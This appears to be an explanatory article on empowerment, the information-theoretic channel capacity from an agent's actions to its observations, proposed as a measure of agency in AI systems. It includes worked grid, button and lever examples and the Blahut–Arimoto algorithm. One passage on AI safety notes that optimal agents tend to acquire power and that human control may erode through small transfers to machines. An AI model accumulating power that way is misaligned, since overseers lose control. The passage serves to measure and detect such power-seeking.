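# Measuring agency in AI systems by the channel capacity from actions to observations

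## Channel capacity as a proposed measure of agency

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes. An agent here is any system that receives observations and emits actions, such as an animal, a robot, or a language model whose text output a program executes as commands. Empowerment is a logarithmic count of the distinguishable futures that the agent can bring about, so two futures make 1 bit, four make 2 bits and eight make 3. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a measure of control. Later authors have proposed it as a measure of agency, including in AI systems.

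The measure needs no list of goals, which makes it attractive to people who evaluate AI systems. They usually assess an agent with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring success. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue that designing these tasks by hand takes a great deal of labour at scale. They also argue that a benchmark records only the end states and milestones its designers specified, so it can miss an agent that pursues another objective or develops abilities nobody thought to test. Their own method computes a score from triples of observation, action and later observation. The researchers give the agents tasks to elicit varied behaviour, but the calculation uses no goal or reward. They report that the resulting score correlates strongly with task scores, and they offer it as a complement to them.

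Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, start instead from dissatisfaction with existing definitions of agency. Engineers often use levels of autonomy, such as those for self-driving cars, as shorthand for agency. These levels treat autonomy as a single spectrum, but a robot may operate autonomously on an orderly factory floor and fail in a crowded public space. Wilson and colleagues want a computable definition that captures more than autonomy and goal-directedness, and they propose empowerment as the metric.

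### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The definition uses a handful of terms from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Entropy is the uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a variable with five equally likely values has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Base 2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Both units are common in work on empowerment, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

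Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows a second variable Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

The sum is over all pairs of values of X and Y. The conditional entropy is 0 if Y determines X, and H(X) if X and Y are independent.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average amount that one learns about X by observing Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

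The second equality means that Y carries exactly as much information about X as X carries about Y.

A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input:

p(y|x)

For a noisy telegraph line, the rule would give the chance that a dot arrives as a dot and the chance that it arrives as a dash. It leaves open how often the sender transmits dots. The mutual information between input and output depends on that choice as well as on the line. Capacity removes the dependence by taking the best choice available:

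C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x)

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information over a channel with an error probability as low as desired.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't by itself show what causes what, which matters for a measure of control. A barometer reading, for example, carries information about a coming storm without causing it. Channel capacity is maximised over the possible input distributions, which assumes a sender with complete control over the input. For this reason, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv call capacity asymmetric and causal in *Empowerment* (2005).

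### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an agent's surroundings as a channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and receives the observation Oₙ that directly follows the last of them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Oₙ), over all distributions p(a₁,…,aₙ)

To calculate the channel capacity for a given situation, one fixes the starting state and the number of steps n, then lists every possible sequence of actions with the probabilities of the final observations that may follow it. These probabilities define the channel, and its capacity is the largest mutual information between action sequences and final observations that any distribution over the sequences can produce. Klyubin and colleagues use a single final observation as a simplification and note that a series of observations, or the agent's memory, could replace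 it.

The mutual information can be written as H(Oₙ) − H(Oₙ|A₁,…,Aₙ). The first term is large when the agent can reach many different observations, and the second is small when each sequence of actions has a predictable result. A high score requires both conditions.

The three authors were looking for something common to several quantities that living things appear to seek. Sugar around a bacterium helps it live longer, which gives it a better chance of reaching other places. Status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, play improved once people discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. The three describe each of these as a local version of having more options.

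Counting actions would be a cruder way to capture this. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain that it fails because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. In their other 2005 paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an agent with a hundred actions whose effects all look the same has no control. An agent has "two futures to choose from" if it can reliably force the world into either of two states and can tell them apart.

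The 2005 measure, empowerment, was deliberately defined to include only effects that the agent can distinguish through its own sensors. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

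### An agent on a grid

The standard illustration is an agent on a square grid that can step in four directions or stay put and always observes its own position. In open space, its five actions lead to five different cells. If it chooses among them with equal probability, the entropy of its next position is log₂ 5 bits, and knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about that position. Its one-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 5 − 0 ≈ 2.32 bits.

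If the agent is in the corner of a walled grid, two of its four moves run into a wall and leave it where it was. Its five actions then produce only three outcomes, and the empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The maximisation matters here because an agent that chose evenly among its five actions would stay in the corner three times out of five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. To reach the capacity, the action distribution must give each outcome a probability of one third, for example by splitting one third among staying put and the two blocked moves.

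Finally, suppose that the next position is random regardless of what the agent does. The observations may still have an entropy of 2.32 bits. But knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0 however the agent chooses its actions, and the empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore distinguishes control from noise even when the observations vary equally in both cases.

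With a longer horizon, the agent can reach more cells, but their number grows more slowly than the number of action sequences. In two steps the agent has 25 possible sequences but only 13 cells to end in, since moving left and then right ends in the same cell as staying put twice. Its two-step empowerment in open space is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. For n steps, Klyubin and colleagues give log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), which is 5.93 bits for five steps, when the agent can reach 61 cells.

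They then added a box and applied the same formula. If the box cannot move, it blocks some routes, and the five-step value near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, the value near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each outcome now includes the positions of both the agent and the box, giving at most about 220 combinations. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

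In these examples every action has only one possible outcome, so the calculation reduces to counting outcomes. With some noise, the result is better read as the logarithm of what Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) call an effective number of outcomes. Their paper, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, gives three-step values for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each attempted move had a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The plotted values ran from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (about 2.2 to 4.0 bits), which corresponds to roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes from 216 possible action sequences. Scores were low in the corners and high in the centre. They also rose around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was on board, because picking up and dropping off gave the taxi more ways to change its situation. Those places are also a taxi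 driver's subgoals, although the calculation included no reward for carrying passengers.

### From robot motivation to AI safety

Psychologists and cyberneticists had expressed similar ideas in words. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) traces them to Rainer Oesterreich, Heinz von Foerster and Martin Seligman. Oesterreich held that different actions should lead to perceivably different outcomes. Von Foerster advised acting to increase the number of choices. Seligman worked on learned helplessness, the harm people suffer when their actions seem to make no difference.

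For its first decade, empowerment was used mainly in research on intrinsic motivation, which tries to give robots and simulated animals reasons to act without an external reward. A measure for this purpose has to work without a task, be computable from the agent's own sensors, and apply to many kinds of body. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tried empowerment on a pole hinged to a moving cart and on Sony's robot dog AIBO. Control engineers normally specify that the pole should stay upright, but Jung and colleagues describe an agent that balances it from a wide range of starting positions just by moving towards states of higher empowerment. Salge and colleagues later put such an agent in a world of movable blocks, where the structures it built depended on what its body could do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats empowerment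 as one of the field's standard quantities.

AI safety researchers first took up empowerment with the opposite aim of keeping it low. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses penalising an agent for its empowerment, so that a cleaning robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. The paper notes that this would not quite work as written, because empowerment counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as only one bit. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed using empowerment to express self-preservation and the protection of a human partner without relying on language. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to avoid harm, but a robot has no ready way to interpret the word "harm".

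More recent work keeps the aim of protecting human options but disputes the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people attain their goals, and how to weigh one person's options against another's. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain why researchers still want a measure of power. Optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, so recognising an AI system that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. Human control may also erode through many small, unremarkable transfers to machines, and noticing this requires a record of the power that people retain.

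The step from control to agency is more recent. Wilson and colleagues illustrate it with a small maze in which a simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is placed at random on one side and an electric shock on the other, and the agent cannot leave a side once it has entered. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, a side or the cue, and its channel capacity is 1 bit. After entering a side, it has one option and a capacity of 0 bits. After visiting the cue, it knows where the cheese is, so all three actions have different expected results and its capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues label these values intermediate, low and high agency, respectively. The same agent can therefore pass from intermediate to high agency within an episode, which suggests that the measure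 reflects the agent's situation and knowledge at least as much as any lasting trait.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) likewise treats agency as making a difference to the outside world. As a check, it uses a system with only one available action, which must score 0. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stricter condition: a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and its observations have some influence on its actions.

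Three questions need answers before the definition can yield a useful measurement of an AI system. The first is which quantity to measure. The influence a system could have may differ greatly from the influence it does have, and an agent that responds to events along the way needs a different formula from one that fixes its actions in advance. The second is whether anyone can estimate that quantity reliably when the observations are web pages or computer files and there are far too many possible actions to list. The third is whether a high score would indicate agency in any sense people ordinarily care about, power of the kind that makes a system dangerous, or only a large number of distinguishable outcomes.

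## Influence an agent could have and influence it does have

The 2005 formula fixes the actions in advance, uses only the final observation, covers a set number of steps and takes the maximum over everything the agent could do. Later researchers have changed each of these choices but kept the name "empowerment". *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers differ even on the input to the channel. It may be the next action, a sequence of actions, or the label of a whole policy, which is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has observed. These versions can rank the same two situations in opposite orders, so a figure in bits means little unless the definition is given with it.

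### Plans, reactions and the record of results

An open-loop agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it starts, while a closed-loop agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. The 2005 definition is open-loop, but a language-model agent is closed-loop, because the program that runs it returns the output of each command before the model writes the next.

Suppose an agent enters a room where a lamp is on or off with equal probability. It looks at the lamp, then either flips the switch or leaves it alone. If it must decide before looking, the lamp ends up lit half the time either way, so its action carries 0 bits about the final state. If it can react to what it sees, it can guarantee a lit lamp or a dark one, which is 1 bit of control. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the same example as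 a logic gate that compares the agent's signal with a random bit from the environment. The capacity is 0 bits if the agent does not know the random bit and 1 bit if it does.

The lamp's score also depends on whether the channel's output is the final observation or the whole series of observations. Someone who sees the lamp before and after the agent acts can work out whether the agent flipped the switch, even if the agent chose without seeing the lamp. Using the whole series therefore raises the open-loop score from 0 bits to 1.

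On the open grid, it matters more whether the score covers only the final cell or the whole path. The five-step score was 5.93 bits for the final cell, but it is 11.61 bits for the whole path because the agent can trace 5⁵ = 3,125 different paths. The additional bits come entirely from different routes to the same cells. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop capacity over the whole trajectory and describe it as the most generous choice. It is never lower than the open-loop or final-state versions, because a fixed plan is also a policy and the final state is part of the trajectory.

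### Which outcomes count, and when

The capacity measured from the agent's observations may also differ from the capacity measured from the state of the world. Capdepuy proves that the capacity from actions to sensors cannot exceed either the capacity from actions to the environment or the capacity of the sensors. A language-model agent might send e-mails and never observe their effects, like the grid agent that could push a box without seeing it. An evaluator with access only to the agent's observations would find 0 bits of control over the recipients, while one who could watch the recipients might find a great deal. Many theoretical papers avoid this problem by assuming that the agent observes the full state, which is rarely true of an agent working on a computer network.

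The capacity also depends on what the agent knows at the start. In another of Capdepuy's examples, an agent in a corridor of three cells can move left, move right or stay. If it starts at one end and knows which, it can reach two cells and has a capacity of 1 bit. If it is equally likely to be at either end and does not know which, each action has two equally likely results and the capacity falls to 0.58 bits.

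Designers sometimes deliberately restrict which outcomes count. Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and counted only changes to the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because learning to lower its own health would count as part of an agent's control over it. The agent could still use all its observations when choosing actions.

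Which of two agents has more empowerment can depend on the horizon. Suppose an agent stands in front of eight one-way doors, each leading to a different sealed room, and must go through one. It has 3 bits of empowerment at every horizon. An agent in the middle of the open grid has less than that at one step (2.32 bits) but more at two (3.70 bits).

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. The chance of stopping after t steps is (1 − γ)γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The average stopping time is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is nine steps when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but someone still has to choose the timescale by setting γ.

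### Feedback and directed information

Mutual information can overstate an agent's influence when its actions respond to its observations. For example, suppose an agent watches ten tosses of a fair coin. It always calls heads before the first toss, and before each later toss it calls the previous result. Its ten calls reveal the first nine results, so the mutual information between calls and tosses is 9 bits, even though the agent has no influence on the coin.

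Tatikonda and Mitter explain the source of the error in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*. The mutual information between the sequences of actions and observations can be written as a sum with one term per observation, and each term involves the whole sequence of actions, including those taken after that observation. With feedback, a later action may respond to the observation and so carry information about it.

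In 1990 the information theorist James Massey published a remedy, directed information. Write A(i:j) for the actions from step i to step j, and O(i:j) for the observations, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number. The directed information from actions to observations over n steps is:

I(A(1:n) → O(1:n)) = Σ I(A(1:i); Oᵢ | O(1:i−1)), for i = 1 to n

The vertical bar means "given". Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation, for someone who already knows all the earlier observations. In the coin example, the calls only repeat earlier tosses, so every term and the total are 0. Permuter works through the same case in *FSCs with and without feedback via directed information* and gets the same answer.

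Mutual information is the sum of the directed information from actions to observations and the directed information from observations to later actions, which Abel and colleagues call the agent's plasticity. The directed information from actions to observations therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and the two are equal when there is no feedback. In the coin example, all 9 bits of mutual information are from the coin to the agent.

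Directed information can still reflect prediction rather than influence if the record is incomplete. If an agent has read a weather forecast that is missing from the log, its announcements will provide information about tomorrow's rain that the earlier observations don't. The formula measures influence only if everything the agent knows about the environment's future comes from the recorded observations.

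Capdepuy used Massey's quantity to define a closed-loop empowerment:

E = max I(A(1:n) → O(1:n)), over all agents

An agent here is any rule that gives a probability for each action after each possible history. Engineers have a separate reason to use the maximum of directed information, because Tatikonda and Mitter prove that it determines how fast a sender can communicate reliably over a channel with feedback. Feedback cannot raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, where each output depends only on the current input, but it can when the channel has a state that persists between actions, as the lamp and most environments do.

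The proof treats each possible rule for reacting to observations as a single input, which turns the problem back into one without feedback. The difficulty is the number of rules, since two actions, two observations and five steps give only 32 action sequences but 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic rules. Directed information allows the calculation to use distributions over actions instead of over rules.

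Massey's formula starts at the first step and covers the same steps for both sequences. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any window of actions, from step a to step b, and any window of observations, from step c to step d:

I(A(a:b) → O(c:d)) = Σ I(A(a:min(b,i)); Oᵢ | A(1:a−1), O(1:i−1)), for i = max(a,c) to d

An evaluator could use this to measure how much an agent's actions in its first ten steps affected what it observed in steps 50 to 60. The formula conditions on the actions before the window so that their effects are not attributed to the window. If all the actions come after all the observations, the result is 0. The values for different windows also add up, so an evaluator can divide a long episode into parts.

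Abel and colleagues present the 2005 measure as a special case for open-loop agents. This is true when the output is the whole series of observations, but not when it is the final observation alone, because the generalised formula conditions on all the earlier ones. For five steps on the open grid, a window containing only the last observation gives at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the agent's fourth position is already known and only its last move is uncertain. The 2005 formula gives 5.93 bits for the same situation. Abel and colleagues leave the design of an efficient estimator to future work, so their definition, which is the most general, is currently also the hardest to apply.

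### Potential and effective empowerment

The choice with the largest consequences for evaluating AI systems is whether to take the maximum at all. Capdepuy contrasts empowerment, which is a capacity, with the information that the agent really sends. Ji, Levine and colleagues call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and observe that researchers sometimes confuse them. For a starting state s and a policy π, they are:

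Effective empowerment: E(π, s) = I(A → O), when the agent follows π from s

Potential empowerment: E(s) = the largest value of E(π, s) that any policy achieves

Effective empowerment never exceeds potential empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for one-step effective empowerment.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker. A hiker who wants high potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because many trails start from it. A hiker with high effective empowerment walks down different trails on different occasions.

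Potential empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the available actions. If the maximum runs over all behaviours, two language models with the same tools have the same potential empowerment in the same state, however much they differ in ability. If both have a command line, for example, the calculation covers every string that anyone could type, including the code for an attack that neither model could devise. Potential empowerment is therefore a reasonable way to compare sets of permissions, such as how much control an agent would gain from a password, but it can't show which of the two models is more capable.

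A strong model may have higher average potential empowerment over an episode because it reaches states with more options, such as an account with administrator rights. This average depends on the model only through the states it reaches, whereas effective empowerment also depends on what the model does in each state.

### Four buttons and four lights

A small example shows how far these quantities can differ. An agent faces four buttons, each of which always turns on its own light. The agent presses one button and sees which light comes on. Its potential empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

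Now suppose each run's task names one of the four lights, with all four equally likely. An evaluator who records many runs can calculate the effective empowerment in two ways. The first is to pool all the runs and ignore the task. The second is to condition on the task, which means calculating the mutual information separately for each task and averaging the results.

| Agent | Potential (bits) | Effective, task left out | Effective, task included | Information from task to light |
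|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the same button | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses a button at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always presses the button the task names | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Presses the named button 70% of the time, and each other button 10% | 2 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The agent that always presses the same button has full control available but uses none of it. The random presser would be useless for any task, yet it reaches the maximum in both effective columns because its choices vary and each one has a visible result.

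The agent that always obeys scores 2 bits if the evaluator leaves the task out of the calculation, because its actions vary across runs and fully determine the light. If the evaluator includes the task, this agent scores 0, because it always does the same thing when given the same task. The less reliable agent scores 1.36 bits with the task included, entirely because its actions vary even when the task is the same.

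The last column is the mutual information between the task and the light that comes on, which equals the difference between the two effective scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that the directed information from actions to outcomes is the information that outcomes provide about the agent's goal plus the influence that remains once the goal is known. For the unreliable agent, the sum is 0.64 + 1.36 = 2 bits.

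Neither effective score isolates the agent's own contribution. If the evaluator leaves out the task, the obedient agent's 2 bits come from whoever assigned the tasks. The score measures only the agent's randomness if the evaluator includes the task.

Noise in the environment widens the gap between potential and effective scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues randomly generated 50,000 one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes that also served as goals. Their simulated agent always chose the action most likely to achieve its goal. The capacity averaged 0.585 bits, of which the agent realised 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent, when measured without conditioning on the goal, and would have realised none when measured with it.

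### Why a deterministic agent scores zero

The obedient agent's zero is an instance of a general result. An agent is deterministic if the history so far leaves it only one possible action. Its first action is then fixed, its second depends only on the first observation, and so on. Anyone who knows the observations up to step i − 1 can therefore work out all the actions up to step i:

H(A(1:i) | O(1:i−1)) = 0

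Each term of the directed information is the mutual information between the agent's actions so far and the next observation, given the earlier observations. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about either variable. If the earlier observations fully determine the actions, no uncertainty about the actions remains, so every term is 0 and so is the sum. This holds in any environment and for episodes of any length. For example, an agent that deletes every file on a server has an effective empowerment of 0 if it was certain to delete them.

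Ordinary mutual information may still be high for such an agent, as it was for the one that called out coin tosses, but all of it then flows from the environment to the agent. Abel and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. They explain that such an environment could not have behaved otherwise, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to.

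Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, give a numerical example with two states and two actions. A policy optimised for plasticity converged to a deterministic rule with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy that maximised effective empowerment was random in both states, choosing evenly between the actions in one state and in a ratio of one to two in the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising directed information are opposite activities, since the best way to pursue a goal tends to be deterministic, while maximising directed information requires randomness.

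This matters for language models because their randomness can be adjusted. A model produces a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one by a weighted random draw. If the program always picks the most likely token, the model becomes deterministic, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Its effective empowerment from a fixed prompt is then 0, whatever it does and however capable it is. Turning the random draws back on can raise the score without making the model more capable. The unreliable button presser could be the same model as the obedient one, run with more random sampling.

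A positive score for a deterministic model must therefore come from something the evaluator did not condition on. Often this is the task. An agent that responds deterministically to N tasks can score at most log₂ N bits, so four tasks allow at most 2 bits. Earlier events can also raise the score. If the evaluator conditions only on the latest observation but the model also responds to older ones, differences between histories will look like free choices by the model. Two laboratories could thus report different scores for the same model because they used different sampling settings, tasks or amounts of context.

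### The maximum over a restricted class

Potential empowerment ignores the model's limits, and effective empowerment depends on its randomness. An evaluator can compromise by maximising over a class of behaviours that the agent could plausibly show. The definition by Abel and colleagues allows this because the evaluator chooses the set of agents to maximise over. A set with one member gives effective empowerment, and the set of all agents gives potential empowerment. Sets in between can reflect limits on a robot's body, memory or computing budget. Enlarging the set never lowers the score.

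Tsiokos gives a simple case called feasible empowerment, which includes only action sequences that the agent's initial budget can cover. The rule is easy to check, but it can wrongly include or exclude sequences if the agent can replenish its resources or if the amount an action uses depends on what happened before. An equivalent for a language-model agent might limit the number of tokens it could use or the money it could spend.

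For a language model, a natural class of behaviours is everything the model does in response to some set of instructions. The evaluator has to allow random choices among these behaviours, because if they are all deterministic and are scored one at a time, each scores 0 and the maximum is also 0. Ji and colleagues avoid this by making the label of the behaviour the input to the channel. They call each labelled behaviour a skill, and measure the mutual information between a randomly chosen skill and the states that follow. A set of skills the agent has learned gives a lower bound on potential empowerment, because a better set might exist.

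This approach gives the last column of the table for the four buttons if the instructions are the labels and the evaluator chooses each one equally often. The obedient agent scores 2 bits, whether or not its program uses random sampling elsewhere. The random presser scores 0 because its instructions do not affect the light. A weaker model that could only tell the two left-hand buttons from the two right-hand ones, and always pressed one particular button in each pair, would score 1 bit. All three would have the same buttons and the same potential empowerment.

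This comes closer to measuring what a particular model can do, but it loses part of empowerment's appeal. The evaluator has to write a set of instructions and, like a benchmark designer, can miss abilities that the instructions don't elicit. With only four instructions, no model can score above 2 bits, even one that has a command line and can use it.

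## Exact calculation with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes is enough only when every action has one certain result. With noise, the possible results of different actions can overlap, and the best way to divide probability among the actions is no longer obvious. In 1972, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published a method for finding it, now called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It calculates the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs, to whatever accuracy the user chooses.

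Jung and colleagues show that giving every action equal probability, though simpler, can greatly underestimate the channel capacity. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Equal probabilities give about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two futures. The error can grow with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent always has two distinguishable futures, but many of its 32 five-step action sequences end in a state it cannot leave. With equal probabilities, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five.

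### The steps of the algorithm

The algorithm needs a table of p(o|a), the probability of each outcome o after each action a. An "action" in the table can also be a whole sequence of actions. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Choose starting probabilities p(a) for the actions. Equal ones are usual, but any will do if none is 0.
2. Calculate the overall probability of each outcome: p(o) = Σ p(a) p(o|a), summed over the actions.
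3. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that average: D(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)], summed over the outcomes.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2^D(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities.

D(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the action's outcome distribution from the average outcome distribution. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and large if the action often produces outcomes that are otherwise rare. Each round therefore moves probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average. The average of D(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information between actions and outcomes.

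If each action has only one possible outcome, a single update reaches the capacity. For the agent in the corner of the walled grid, the first update gives each of the three outcomes a total probability of one third, which raises the mutual information from 1.37 bits to the capacity of 1.58 bits.

### A lever and a light

The algorithm takes more rounds on a noisy example, in which an agent can pull a lever or leave it alone. Pulling the lever turns a light on half the time, and the light never comes on without a pull.

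With equal probabilities, the light is on a quarter of the time and off three quarters of the time. The two divergences are:

D(pull) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits

D(leave) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits

The mutual information is their average, 0.311 bits. Leaving the lever alone scores higher because its result is certain, while a pull adds noise.

For the update, the agent's probability of pulling becomes 0.5 × 2^0.208 = 0.577 and its probability of leaving the lever alone becomes 0.5 × 2^0.415 = 0.667. These sum to 1.244, and dividing by that total gives a pull probability of 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

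| Round | Probability of pulling | D(pull) | D(leave) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In the limit, the agent pulls the lever 40 per cent of the time and the capacity is log₂(5/4), or 0.322 bits. Both divergences then equal the capacity, so shifting probability from one action to the other does not increase the mutual information. At the optimum for any channel, every action the agent uses has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a higher one.

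### Bounds and convergence

Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the capacity. The lower bound is the mutual information under the current action probabilities, since the capacity is the maximum mutual information over all action probabilities. The upper bound is the largest D(a) in the round, because the mutual information under any action probabilities is at most the average of the round's D(a) values weighted by those probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

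For the lever, the bounds on the capacity are 0.311 and 0.415 bits after the first round, and 0.321 and 0.345 bits after the fourth. The mutual information is within 0.001 bits of the capacity by the fourth round, but the two bounds are not within 0.001 bits of each other until the eleventh.

Naiss and Permuter (2010), in *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information*, explain why the algorithm converges by showing that it alternates between two easier problems. Suppose an observer sees the outcome and assigns a probability q(a|o) to each action that might have caused it. The average of log₂ [q(a|o)/p(a)] measures how much the observer learns. For fixed action probabilities p(a), this average is largest when the observer applies Bayes' rule, and it then equals the mutual information. For a fixed q, the action probabilities in step 4 maximize it. Neither update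 can lower the average, and because it is concave in p and q together, the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

The algorithm's speed depends on the channel. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) retraces Arimoto's argument that the divergence between the optimal action probabilities and the current ones falls in each round by at least the remaining error in capacity. If the algorithm starts with m equally likely actions, this divergence is at most log m. The error therefore exceeds a tolerance ε for at most about (log m)/ε rounds. For the lever and a tolerance of 0.001 bits, this bound is 1,000 rounds, far more than the four the algorithm takes.

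Fasoulakis and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks exponentially until it reaches any fixed tolerance, and they state a much smaller limit on the number of rounds, of order log((log m)/ε). However, they treat the rate of shrinkage as a constant in that limit, while the rate guaranteed by their proof depends on ε and log m. When that dependence is included, the guarantee is no better than Arimoto's. Their result describes how the error falls on a given channel, but it doesn't ensure that the number of rounds will stay small as the number of actions grows.

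On some channels, the algorithm needs many rounds to reach high precision. If an action has a divergence equal to the capacity but zero probability in the optimal distribution, the error may fall only in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen amount, but in a slow case the estimate can change by only a millionth of a bit per round while the error is still around a thousandth of a bit. Naiss and Permuter stop when the gap between the bounds is small enough, which guarantees the accuracy in every case.

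### What the calculation needs and what it costs

The algorithm needs the full table of probabilities and a complete list of inputs, and it has to run separately for each starting state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that empowerment over a fixed number of steps, unlike a value function in reinforcement learning, can't be calculated recursively from the values of neighbouring states. The taxi world of Jung and colleagues has 500 states, so a complete map of empowerment takes 500 runs, each with 216 three-step action sequences.

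Each round takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of outcomes. The number of outcomes is often manageable, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the action sequence. An agent with seventeen actions, as in the game Crafter, has 17¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹², ten-step sequences. Storing one eight-byte probability for each would take about 16 terabytes, not counting any table of outcomes.

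Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, ran the algorithm on a single graphics processor for a channel that randomly deletes bits from a message. For 29-bit messages, which give about 540 million inputs, the hardest cases took up to 1,100 rounds of about 400 seconds each, or five days. They also handled 31-bit messages, with 2.1 billion inputs, but only for some output lengths and with a looser tolerance in the slowest cases. To avoid storing the full table, the program rebuilt its entries from smaller tables, using the regular structure of the deletion channel. Few environments offer an equivalent shortcut, and even 540 million inputs would cover only seven steps of the seventeen-action game.

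The number of possible text actions is far beyond this range. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token actions in a single step. Most of these strings are gibberish and would produce the same error message. Inputs with identical outcomes can share a single row without changing the capacity, but an evaluator would first have to know which strings have identical outcomes.

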